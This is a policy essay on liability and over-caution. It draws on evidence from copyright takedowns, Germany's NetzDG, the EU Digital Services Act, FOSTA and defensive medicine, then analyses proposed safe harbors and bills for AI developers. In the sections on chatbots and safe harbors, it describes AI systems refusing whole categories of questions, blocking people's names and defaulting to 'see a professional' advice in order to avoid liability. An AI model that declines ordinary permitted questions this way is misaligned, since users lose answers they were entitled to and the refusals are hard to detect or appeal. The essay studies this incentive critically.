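There is no known award of damages for an AI's false answer, so nobody can yet measure how AI developers respond when their liability rises. Online platforms and doctors have faced changes in liability for decades, and researchers have measured their responses. Platforms often removed lawful material to avoid liability, which researchers call over-removal, and doctors gave extra treatment with little visible benefit to patients. In some cases, though, liability seems to have reduced harm.

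### Copyright complaints

Section 230, the American immunity for online services, does not cover intellectual property, as the legal scholar Goodyear explains. Congress wrote a separate rule for copyright in 1998, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It is a safe harbor, meaning that it protects a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. For a service that hosts users' files, the procedure has four steps:

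1. A copyright owner sends the service a notice that identifies the work and the page carrying the copy.
2. The service promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter notice disputing the claim.
4. The owner then has ten days to sue the user. If he doesn't, the service may restore the material and stays protected.

Search engines have to remove links but don't have to tell anybody. According to *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2020), the comparable EU rule covers all kinds of illegal material and leaves the procedure to each member state.

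A service that loses the copyright safe harbor can owe up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while someone who sends a false takedown notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. Suppose a service earns $10 from a video and would owe the full $150,000 if it wrongly left the video up. Removing the video costs the service only $10 even if the video is lawful, so on average it loses less by removing the video whenever the chance of having to pay is above 1 in 15,000.

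Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, asked 29 online services how they handle copyright takedown notices. Most said they took material down even when they were unsure about the claim, and four said they removed everything named in a notice. One service with a careful review process described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Some services did reject notices, mainly those that received few and had a loyal community of users, because they depended on their users' good will. In 2014, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76 percent of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62 percent of 176.

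The team also drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests in a public archive, nearly all sent to Google's web search over six months, and found that 28.4 percent were of questionable validity. In 4.2 percent, the targeted page plainly had nothing to do with the copyrighted work. Agents for the musician Usher, for example, had asked Google to remove a film of *The Fall of the House of Usher*. Another 15.4 percent did not clearly identify the work or the copy, and 7.3 percent targeted copying that the law may allow as fair use. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70 percent were doubtful. One person had sent more than half of these, and without her requests the figure was 38 percent.

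Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the study by Urban and colleagues propaganda. They objected that its web sample contained only 1,826 requests, almost all to one search engine, and did not cover sites such as YouTube that host users' files. They also argued that "questionable" is a loose category, since a possible fair use defense does not make a notice wrong. These objections reasonably limit what can be concluded from the 30 percent figure, which is often quoted as if it were an error rate. Google helped fund the research, although Urban and colleagues say that no funder directed it or saw the results early.

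But one of the critics' numbers supports the study's account of how services behave. They point out that Google complied with 97.5 percent of requests. If it treated the sampled requests like the rest, it refused at most 2.5 in every 100. Even if all of those refusals were for questionable requests, it still granted about 26 of the 28 questionable ones.

Researchers can come closer to measuring wrongful removal by posting material they know is lawful and then complaining about it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society keeps a list of such experiments. In 2004 a Dutch group posted a nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it under another name. Seven of the ten removed it. Researchers at Oxford tried something similar with an essay by John Stuart Mill. The British provider took it down without question, but the American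 one first asked the complainant for the formal statements that section 512 requires, some of them under penalty of perjury. These tests are small and old.

Other studies on the list are more favorable to the system. In a sample of requests about Israeli websites, at least 88 percent of the genuine copyright complaints identified clear infringement and only 5 percent were probably wrong. However, two-thirds of all the requests concerned damage to somebody's reputation, not copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender who used the copyright procedure because it worked.

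### Why few people contest a removal

Counter notices are meant to correct mistaken removals, but only one of the people Urban's team questioned received more than a handful a year. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of this research, cites American film industry figures of eight counter notices for about 25 million web addresses, and takes such rates as a sign that wrongful removals go unchallenged. The rate must be low partly because many of those addresses did hold pirated films, but fear matters too. In a survey of 1,296 people on the Stanford list, only 34 percent said they would contest a removal they thought was mistaken.

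Platforms have less reason to remove material when wrongful removals cost them money. The researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment in which people whose material had been removed could pay a deposit to take the dispute to an independent arbiter. If they won, they got the deposit back and the platform paid the cost. The Stanford list reports that this discouraged blanket removal and raised the number of correct decisions. Volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like a platform's legal department, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the service in the example also had to pay $1,000 for each wrongful removal, it would keep the video as long as the chance of losing was below about 1 in 150, instead of 1 in 15,000. If only one user in a hundred objected, the threshold would be about 1 in 7,500, so the penalty would have little effect.

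### Germany's fines for leaving hate online

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks with more than two million registered users in the country to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The government could fine a company up to €50 million for failing to do so, but not for removing legal posts.

In the law's first six months, Facebook removed 21.2 percent of the posts reported under it, YouTube 27.1 percent and Twitter 10.8 percent, according to Erickson and Kretschmer. Critics had expected mass deletion, but a platform that removed whatever users complained about would have had a rate near 100 percent. The figures don't show whether the platforms removed the right posts, and the German government's 2020 review lacked the data to judge this, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech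 on German Twitter*.

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, makes the strongest claim of over-removal. Researchers collected 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and recorded which ones disappeared within two weeks in the summer of 2023. Lawyers judged that 99.7 percent of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9 percent of the deleted YouTube comments in Germany were legal, compared with 94.6 percent on both platforms in Sweden, and 92.1 percent on Facebook and 87.5 percent on YouTube in France.

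This evidence against the law is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Deleted comments also included spam, which a platform would remove under any law. A high share of legal comments among those deleted can mean that illegal comments were rare, and without figures from before 2018 nobody can tell what changed. The deletion rates also only partly fit the theory. German YouTube channels lost 11.5 percent of their comments, more than French or Swedish ones, but German Facebook pages lost only 0.6 percent, half the French rate.

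*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared tweets from before and after Germany's NetzDG law. It used Google software to score the offensiveness of about 811,000 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. After the law, the score fell by 19 percent relative to the average among users who had previously been the most offensive, and by 5 percent among followers of the far-right party AfD, both compared with other users. Neither figure isolates the law's effect.

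The AfD entered the national parliament in the same weeks, which may be why its followers changed. The larger figure is hard to attribute to the law, because people chosen for an extreme record tend to look milder later even without the law.

The team also found that attacks on refugees fell more after the law in places with more AfD followers on Facebook, by 1 percent for each additional standard deviation of followers. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in places with more and fewer followers. The fall after the law was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and surveys showed no change in attitudes to refugees, so the law may have made attacks harder to organize. Visitor numbers on the regulated platforms rose by 8.1 percent compared with other platforms and countries.

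These results don't contradict the Vanderbilt ones. The software measured offensiveness, and "I don't like refugees", a legal opinion, scored 0.41 out of 1, about the average for the sample. A fall in the average can therefore come partly from the loss of lawful posts that platforms deleted or users decided not to write. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say that a full judgment would have to count any loss of free speech, which is harder to measure. Two of the three researchers, Schwarz and Jiménez Durán, report in *Moderating Without Censuring* that political discussion on Twitter did not decline significantly. They add that in other work they found that removing toxic posts can distort debate as much as removing whole topics.

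### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all platforms since February 2024. It keeps the threat of fines, up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but also requires platforms to explain their removals and hear appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won 30 percent of those appeals. Independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

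People appeal when they think they have a good case, so 30 percent is not the error rate for all removals. It does show that platforms make very many mistakes and will correct them when appealing is easy. By contrast, few American users contest copyright removals, where losing can mean a lawsuit.

Liability explains only some of these removals. The Commission says that 99 percent of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own rules rather than responding to a report of illegal content. But platforms' rules are hard to separate from their legal duties because, as *Facts and Where to Find Them* points out, a platform can simplify compliance by banning more than the law does. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions by eight large platforms over four months and found that most were automatic and 99 percent applied across the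 whole region. A rule that a platform adopts because of one country's law can therefore affect users in the region's other countries.

Platforms also leave up a lot of content that they should remove. HateAid (2025), a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, found that YouTube removed only about a third of the content reported to it, and that removal rates for illegal content on Facebook and Instagram fell sharply in early 2025. The official data can't show how common each kind of mistake is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared two sets of figures that the law requires and found that X reported 388,095 actions on users' notices in one and none in the other.

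Matthias Kettemann, a law professor, argues in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026) that a law which punishes missed removals more than wrongful ones makes platforms too cautious. He wants regulators to treat careless over-removal as a risk in its own right. Virkkunen (2026), answering for the Commission, pointed to the explanations and appeals as the safeguard. These help, but a user who wins an appeal normally only gets the post back, so wrongful removals still have little consequence for the platform.

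### Closing a section altogether

A platform that can't tell which posts are dangerous may drop the whole category. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of Section 230's protection for services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including ads for ordinary dates. It explained that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Pounced.org, a small dating site, shut down and gave the law as a reason.

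The evidence is limited to the companies' own announcements, and there is no comparison group, but the timing and stated reasons leave little doubt about why they acted. Enforcement played almost no part. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision. Craigslist closed its personals in response to what a court might decide, and because the ads were free, it lost little revenue.

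### Doctors who can be sued

Doctors can respond to liability by taking more care, but a platform often can't when it is judging a stranger's post. The extra care may make patients safer, or it may only produce a better record for court, a response economists call defensive medicine.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) used records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, on essentially all its elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared states that had made malpractice suits less threatening in those years, for example by capping damages, with states that had not. Where reforms limited liability directly, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Reforms that limited liability only indirectly had little effect.

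*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the effect was larger for patients with milder disease. We would expect defensive treatment among these patients, because the arguments for and against an aggressive procedure are most evenly balanced for them. By the article's estimate, the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

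States that passed reforms may have differed from the others in ways that also affected spending. The findings are also limited to two heart conditions in older people. In 2004, the US Congressional Budget Office applied similar methods to a broader set of illnesses and found no such savings.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a cleaner comparison in the American military. During the period they studied, active-duty personnel could not sue over treatment in a military hospital, but family members treated in the same hospitals could. Anyone treated in a civilian hospital could also sue, and the closure of some base hospitals moved patients to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, removing the possibility of a lawsuit cut spending on hospital stays by 5 percent. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable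 harm to patients, though they called their evidence suggestive.

The true effect may be larger, since a doctor who sees patients who can sue alongside patients who can't may treat them similarly. However, soldiers are younger and fitter than most patients, so careful treatment had less harm to prevent.

In both studies, the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to perform more procedures, with little measurable improvement in safety. Insurers and taxpayers paid for most of the extra treatment, so it cost doctors little and sometimes earned them money. The legal standard was also vague, so doctors who might have to satisfy a jury years later had a reason to order any test a lawyer could fault them for skipping.

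### A few cents' worth of Teflon

Liability can also affect a supplier that has little control over the final product. In the 1980s, a small American company, Vitek, made jaw implants coated with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars on lawyers. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling material for permanent implants.

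*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, although patenting of the raw materials did not fall significantly. Patents are an imperfect measure because they don't show how many patients went without a useful device. Still, the comparison is convincing evidence that the lawsuits reduced implant patenting, since they began with one company's failure and not with a general decline in implants.

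Earlier research found that liability can also encourage invention. When American states limited doctors' liability, patents for medical devices fell, especially in fields where patients sue most often. One likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that reduces the risk of mistakes. Doctors could not easily stop treating patients, so they were willing to pay for better tools, whereas DuPont could leave the implant business with little effect on the company.

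### When liability improved safety

The table sets out the conditions each group faced.

| Setting | Gain from carrying on | What the law required | Cost of too much caution | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | Small for any one post | Clear: remove after notice | Almost none | Removal when unsure |
| NetzDG | Small for any one post | Clear deadline, but legality often hard to judge | No fine | Less offensive posts, probably some lawful ones lost |
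| FOSTA | Small next to the rest of the business | Unclear | Almost none | Closed a whole section |
| Malpractice | Large: doctors live by treating patients | Unclear | Mostly fell on insurers | Extra treatment |
| Implant materials | A few cents per implant | Unclear for suppliers | Almost none | Stopped supplying |

How much companies and doctors gained from an activity best predicts whether they withdrew from it when it exposed them to liability. Craigslist and DuPont left activities that earned them almost nothing, while doctors, who had more to gain, kept practicing. The small services that resisted weak copyright notices also fit the pattern, because their business depended on users who would have objected if the services had complied.

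Clear rules alone didn't prevent excess caution. Section 512 is about as clear as a liability rule can be, and platforms removed a lot of material because removal was the required step. A clear rule helps when the step it requires is the one that makes people safer. Unclear rules did worse because companies and doctors had to guess, and the safest guess was for companies to withdraw and for doctors to order another test.

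No one in the table faced much of a penalty for being too cautious. The Digital Services Act comes closest to an exception, because its appeals at least reveal overcautious decisions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues' results suggest that a law can reduce real harm even without a penalty for over-removal, if the posts it targets are harmful enough. Some of the loss of speech would then be justified, but the evidence doesn't establish how much speech was lost.

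### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A platform can usually only leave a post up or take it down, because it didn't write the post and can't correct it. An AI developer can train the model further, check the answer against its sources, or have the system decline a single question. Studies of platforms therefore probably exaggerate how often a developer would respond to liability by suppressing content, since platforms lack the most useful alternatives.

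*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them, which should distort debate less. A chatbot can soften its own answers in the same way, but an answer that a developer has softened to avoid trouble may also leave out a true accusation.

After a complaint, the positions of AI developers and platforms look more alike. When someone writes that a chatbot has called him a criminal, the developer, like a platform, has to judge a stranger's claim about facts it doesn't know. The developer can end the risk by filtering his name, as blocked names in ChatGPT showed. Daphne Keller, who handled removal requests at Google, observes in WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) that small services handle copyright notices much as services handle defamation complaints in countries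 where the law requires removal. If she is right, the best available forecast is that developers will also remove content when they are unsure and a complaint would be expensive to investigate. Developers should also expect some people to complain about true statements they want removed, as happened in the Israeli sample.

Wrongly withheld answers from chatbots are harder to correct than wrongly deleted posts on platforms. When YouTube deletes a video, the person who made it notices and can appeal. An answer that a chatbot withholds has no author, and nobody has a right to have it restored. The user sees only a refusal and can't tell whether the missing answer was true. An appeals procedure like the EU's would therefore catch few such errors.

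The evidence on doctors fits AI developers better than the evidence on platforms in one respect, because a doctor, like a developer, can improve the service. Doctors facing liability gave more care, but the extra care did little measurable good. A chatbot's nearest equivalent to that extra care is advice to see a professional, which costs the developer nothing and leaves the patient or insurer to pay for the visit. Doctors were paid for additional tests, whereas a developer usually bears the cost of an additional check on an answer. The developer therefore has less reason than a doctor to overdo expensive precautions and more reason to prefer free ones.

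## Safe harbors for AI developers

Congress protected platforms from copyright suits on the condition that they remove allegedly infringing material, and platforms removed a great deal of it. A safe harbor for AI developers could require a different precaution, and the choice matters because firms will tend to invest in whichever one is required.

### How a safe harbor changes a firm's costs

In the accident model, a strictly liable firm pays for its care and for the harm that remains. Suppose a law protects any firm that spends at least c on care. A firm that spends less is still strictly liable, but once it spends c, it no longer pays damages. Another dollar of care would still prevent harm, but it would not save the firm any money, so the firm stops at c unless its customers will pay for more.

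Under negligence, liability also drops sharply once a firm takes enough care, but a court decides how much was enough only after the harm. A safe harbor tells the firm in advance, so the firm has less reason to take excessive precautions or refuse questions out of fear of liability. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that unclear liability rules could make models too cautious to discuss complex or sensitive subjects. However, a safe harbor doesn't guarantee that the level of care it requires is the best one, or that meeting it prevents any harm.

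Most safe harbors are optional, which limits how costly their conditions can be. The chatbot firm in the worked example earns $150,000. If it is strictly liable and every victim claims, its best alternative is to stop answering questions about people, so it will accept any condition that costs less than $150,000. If only one harm in twenty leads to a claim, the firm can do nothing and expect to pay $20,000 in damages, so it will reject any condition that costs more than that. Firms will therefore accept a safe harbor with costly conditions only if they expect to pay a lot without it. There is no known award of damages for an AI's false answer, so developers would gain little from a safe harbor today except lower legal bills.

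### What each condition buys

Four kinds of condition seem possible for false answers: a disclaimer, a documented process for managing risk, a tested error rate, and a procedure for correcting errors after a complaint. The worked example shows what each would lead the firm to do if it were otherwise strictly liable, every victim claimed, and meeting the condition ended all damages. It needs a few more assumptions:

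- A written risk policy with regular audits costs $30,000 and catches a few faults, leaving $360,000 of harm.
- A higher confidence threshold costs nothing to set and cuts the harm to $160,000, but the system then declines questions that account for 60 percent of its value and revenue.
- The test requires the firm to at least halve the harm from wrong answers.
- One person in twenty complains, and the firm responds by blocking that person's name.

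The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Condition | Firm's most profitable way to meet it | Firm's profit | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Refuse all questions about people | 0 | 0 |
| Disclaimer | Add a notice | 145 | +115 |
| Documented process | Write the policy and pay for audits | 120 | +110 |
| Test of wrong answers only | Raise the confidence threshold | 60 | +40 |
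| Test of wrong and correct answers | Ground the answers | 30 | +220 |
| Correction after notice | Block the names of people who complain | 142.5 | +95 at most |

In this example, every safe harbor is better for society than strict liability alone because the firm keeps the service running, but some are much better than others. The test that counts both kinds of answer benefits society the most and earns the firm the least, so developers would have a reason to lobby for one of the others. If only one harm in twenty led to a claim, the firm would volunteer only for the disclaimer or the correction procedure, the two conditions that cost it less than $20,000.

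### Dean Ball's licensed certifiers

The most detailed proposal for a safe harbor comes from the American policy researcher Dean Ball. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let private organizations write and enforce the condition under government supervision. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set safety standards. The bodies need technical and legal expertise, and independence from the industry.
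2. A developer that wants protection chooses one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the published standards and audits it every year.
3. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that others cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws the certificate.
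5. The commission audits the bodies too, and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology like the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks that making a developer pay for whatever people do with AI would be like making it pay for the harms of civilization. Lawsuits would also leave the first safety standards to judges and juries without special expertise, who would set them in whichever cases happened to come to court. Claimants tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it is the most to blame.

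Ball's safe harbor would do little for a developer accused of making false statements. People who searched for Ashley MacIsaac used Google as Google intended, so his claim did not involve misuse. The protection would matter if a user deliberately had a chatbot invent an accusation and then published it, but even then certifiers would focus on physical injury and lost property. Ball says legislators could add other harms if they widened the protection to match. Certifiers could then test a system's statements about people, and developers that passed could receive protection from defamation suits.

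### Stale standards, lenient certifiers and unpaid victims

Standards for AI quickly become outdated. Ball argues that private bodies can rewrite them without waiting for a legislature, and that competing bodies will try different methods, including tests that AI systems help to write. He would also certify companies instead of individual models, because earlier rules based on a model's size missed the newer reasoning models. That failure is a good argument for keeping numerical thresholds out of statutes. But Ball also says that developers update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit could miss a lot.

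A fixed accuracy threshold can quickly become useless. A score of 10 on AA-Omniscience would have been a demanding requirement in late 2025, but the best models now score several times that on harder questions. A certifier could instead require developers to stay close to the current leader, although this doesn't help if the whole industry spends too little on safety.

Developers might also choose whichever certifier asked least of them. Under Ball's proposal, if a company certified by a lenient body causes a major harm, the commission can revoke that body's license, and every company it certified then loses its safe harbor. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers and the careless firms they attract.

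This threat is credible only if the commission would strip protection from several large AI companies at once, including some that did nothing wrong. Ball calls the power blunt and reserves it for serious misconduct. It also suits a single disaster better than thousands of false statements that each harm one person, because no single falsehood would justify revoking a license. A rule could require certifiers to publish how often the systems they approve give false answers. Outsiders could then repeat the tests and expose a lenient certifier before any disaster.

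The third objection is that victims would lose the defendant most able to pay. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be penniless or impossible to find. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators that existing law would already do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

Ball answers that lawsuits compensate people badly. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. These figures support replacing lawsuits with a fund that, like the vaccine program, pays people without a lawsuit. Ball does not propose such a fund, and his scheme would pay victims nothing.

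Ball also offers weaker versions of the protection. In one, it could shrink or end when an incident causes more than $500 million of property damage. This would not help people whom an AI system defames, since even the $24.7 million that Wolf River Electric says it lost is only about a twentieth of that threshold. Another version would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. This suits false answers better, because a victim like the Munich publisher could still win by showing that the cited page never mentioned the publisher. Ball expects that some developers would not join if the protection were weaker.

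Ball (2025) would keep a role for tort law. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a bill Ball drafted, would strengthen the common law as a way of holding developers accountable. It would also introduce transparency rules and a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

### How a weak rule for one firm can reduce safety

Legislators also have to decide which firm must meet a condition, since one company often builds a model and another adapts it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a general developer that raises a system's safety from zero to b₀ and a specialist that raises it further, to b₁. Both earn more when the finished product is safer, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, if the developer receives a share s of the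 revenue, the payoffs are:

- developer: s·b₁ − b₀²
- specialist: (1 − s)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

With no regulation and an equal split, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. Knowing this, the developer stops investing in safety and earns half of 0.49, or 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and is left with about 0.005. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49 even though the specialist obeys the rule.

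A lower minimum can reduce safety more. At a minimum of 0.38, the developer earns 0.19 by investing nothing and 0.1875 by contributing, so it invests nothing and safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer contributes again and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some minimum reduces safety.

Minimums for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than before. A simple promise between them would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75. The regulation requires the specialist to continue to 1.

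The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. That is realistic for a medical tool that gives wrong doses, but much less so for a product that makes false statements about strangers. If nobody pays for accuracy about strangers, neither firm invests in it voluntarily, so a weak rule has no voluntary investment to reduce. The model also uses fixed minimums rather than damages, but it is still relevant to safe harbors because in both cases the firm tends to do the least that the rule accepts.

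### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would divide responsibility in a way that raises the same concern. It would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025.

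It directly concerns false answers, because it defines an error to include output that is false, misleading or fabricated in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. To receive immunity, a developer would have to:

- publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the system's behavior, including those that users can't see
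- tell professionals clearly about its known limitations and failures
- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure

The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. Immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and a developer that made an update late would lose immunity only for harm that the delay caused.

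None of these conditions sets a minimum level of accuracy. A developer could report that its system invents one legal citation in five and still be immune. The disclosures would be more useful than a warning in a footer, since evidence suggests that people catch more errors when they know where a system tends to fail. A law firm could also compare model cards and buy the more accurate tool.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office argues that professionals should verify AI output and stand behind their advice. A database of more than 1,400 legal cases involving AI hallucinations shows that many don't verify it. In Laufer and colleagues' terms, the bill would hold professionals to a minimum standard of care and developers only to a standard of disclosure. A developer that could count on lawyers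 to check its citations would have less reason to improve them.

The immunity would also cover claims by people other than the professional's client. If a lawyer's research tool falsely identified a stranger as a felon, the bill's wording would appear to protect the developer from the stranger's claim, leaving the stranger to sue the lawyer. The immunity would not have protected Google from MacIsaac's claim, because the people who read the summary about him were not using it to provide professional services. Congress did not pass the bill by its planned start date of 1 December 2025.

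### What the states have enacted

Some state laws protect firms that follow a recognized risk framework, but they protect developers from private claims over false answers much less than their descriptions suggest. One is the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes several safe harbors in the act and a demanding standard for proving algorithmic bias, which requires intent. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that the act gives a defense to firms that follow the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or a comparable one. The NIST framework sets out how to identify, measure and manage risks, but it has no maximum error rate.

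According to Lathrop GPM, a law firm, the AI laws of Texas, California, Utah and Colorado do not let individuals sue under them. State officials enforce these laws, so a defense under the Texas act mainly helps a firm against the state. Colorado's 2024 law explicitly leaves all other legal claims unchanged, according to IRMI, a risk management publisher, so someone defamed by a chatbot could still sue. IRMI also notes that a firm has to prove to the attorney general that it meets the conditions for the defense. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required firms to take steps to discover and correct violations, a stronger condition than having a written program. Fryc reports that a working group has since proposed dropping the references to outside frameworks.

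Utah's laws come closer to addressing false answers. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that a business cannot escape the state's consumer protection law by blaming a statement on generative AI. An amendment narrowed the duty to disclose AI use so that it covers only high-risk interactions and, according to Orrick, a law firm, added a safe harbor for firms that disclose AI use in advance. The safe harbor rewards firms for telling users they are talking to a machine, whether or not its answers are true.

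Another Utah law covers mental health chatbots. According to the National Law Review, the supplier must write a policy on the chatbot's purpose and limits, involve therapists in developing its review process, and test that it poses no greater risk to users than a therapist would, along with meeting about ten other requirements. The comparison with a therapist is the nearest existing example of a tested standard for a chatbot's answers. It should also stay useful longer than a benchmark score, because therapists don't improve as fast as AI models. But the two risks will be hard to compare, since serious harm is rare and a short trial may not reveal it.

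Fryc also lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability claims. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system according to industry best practice, and send the state attorney general a data sheet with the system's known risks, test results and steps to reduce the risks. The bills set no minimum test score.

Safety frameworks can affect liability even without a safe harbor. Fryc writes that courts often accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and that following NIST's standards could decide most strict liability cases over AI. The second claim seems too strong, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Fryc's own examples include manufacturers that met industry standards but failed to avoid punitive damages because they resisted safer designs or ignored a known danger.

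### The movement toward more liability

In 2026 much of the activity in Washington moved away from safe harbors. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports holding developers financially responsible and thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. An exemption for developers would undermine that approach. The Fulcrum (2026) describes a White House framework under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. Ball's safe harbor would fit that framework better than it would fit Bessent's position. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing US law covers AI agents that cause harm on their own.

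Several proposals would fill that gap. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, whose full name Targeted News Service gives as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The draft targets what agents do rather than what chatbots tell their users, though it could conceivably cover an agent that emails a false accusation to someone's employer. A still narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

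Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care for the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The bill's text was not public in mid-September. The duty would not cover a chatbot's false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, but the override could affect such cases if its final wording covered state chatbot laws.

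Of these proposals, the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, matters most for false answers. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), which would settle by statute a question that American courts have left open. The bill has separate sections on the liability of developers and of the businesses that deploy their systems, and a title on unfair contract terms that limit liability (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would similarly treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and rule out the defense that the model acted on its own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, about whom Google's Gemma invented a rape accusation, released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026 that would also override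 state AI rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026).

| Measure | Status | Effect on developers' liability | Does it touch false answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | In force | Defense for following a risk framework | Hardly: private suits continue as before |
| Utah consumer law | In force | AI is no excuse; protection for disclosing its use | Yes, for false statements to consumers |
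| Utah mental health chatbot law | Enacted | Defense for tested and supervised chatbots | Yes, for harmful advice |
| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills | Proposed | Protection for testing and reporting | Only if an answer counts as a product |
| RISE Act | Proposed | Immunity in return for disclosure | Yes, in professional use |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposed | Opens AI systems to product claims | Yes, potentially |
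| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Easier suits over agents | Mostly not |
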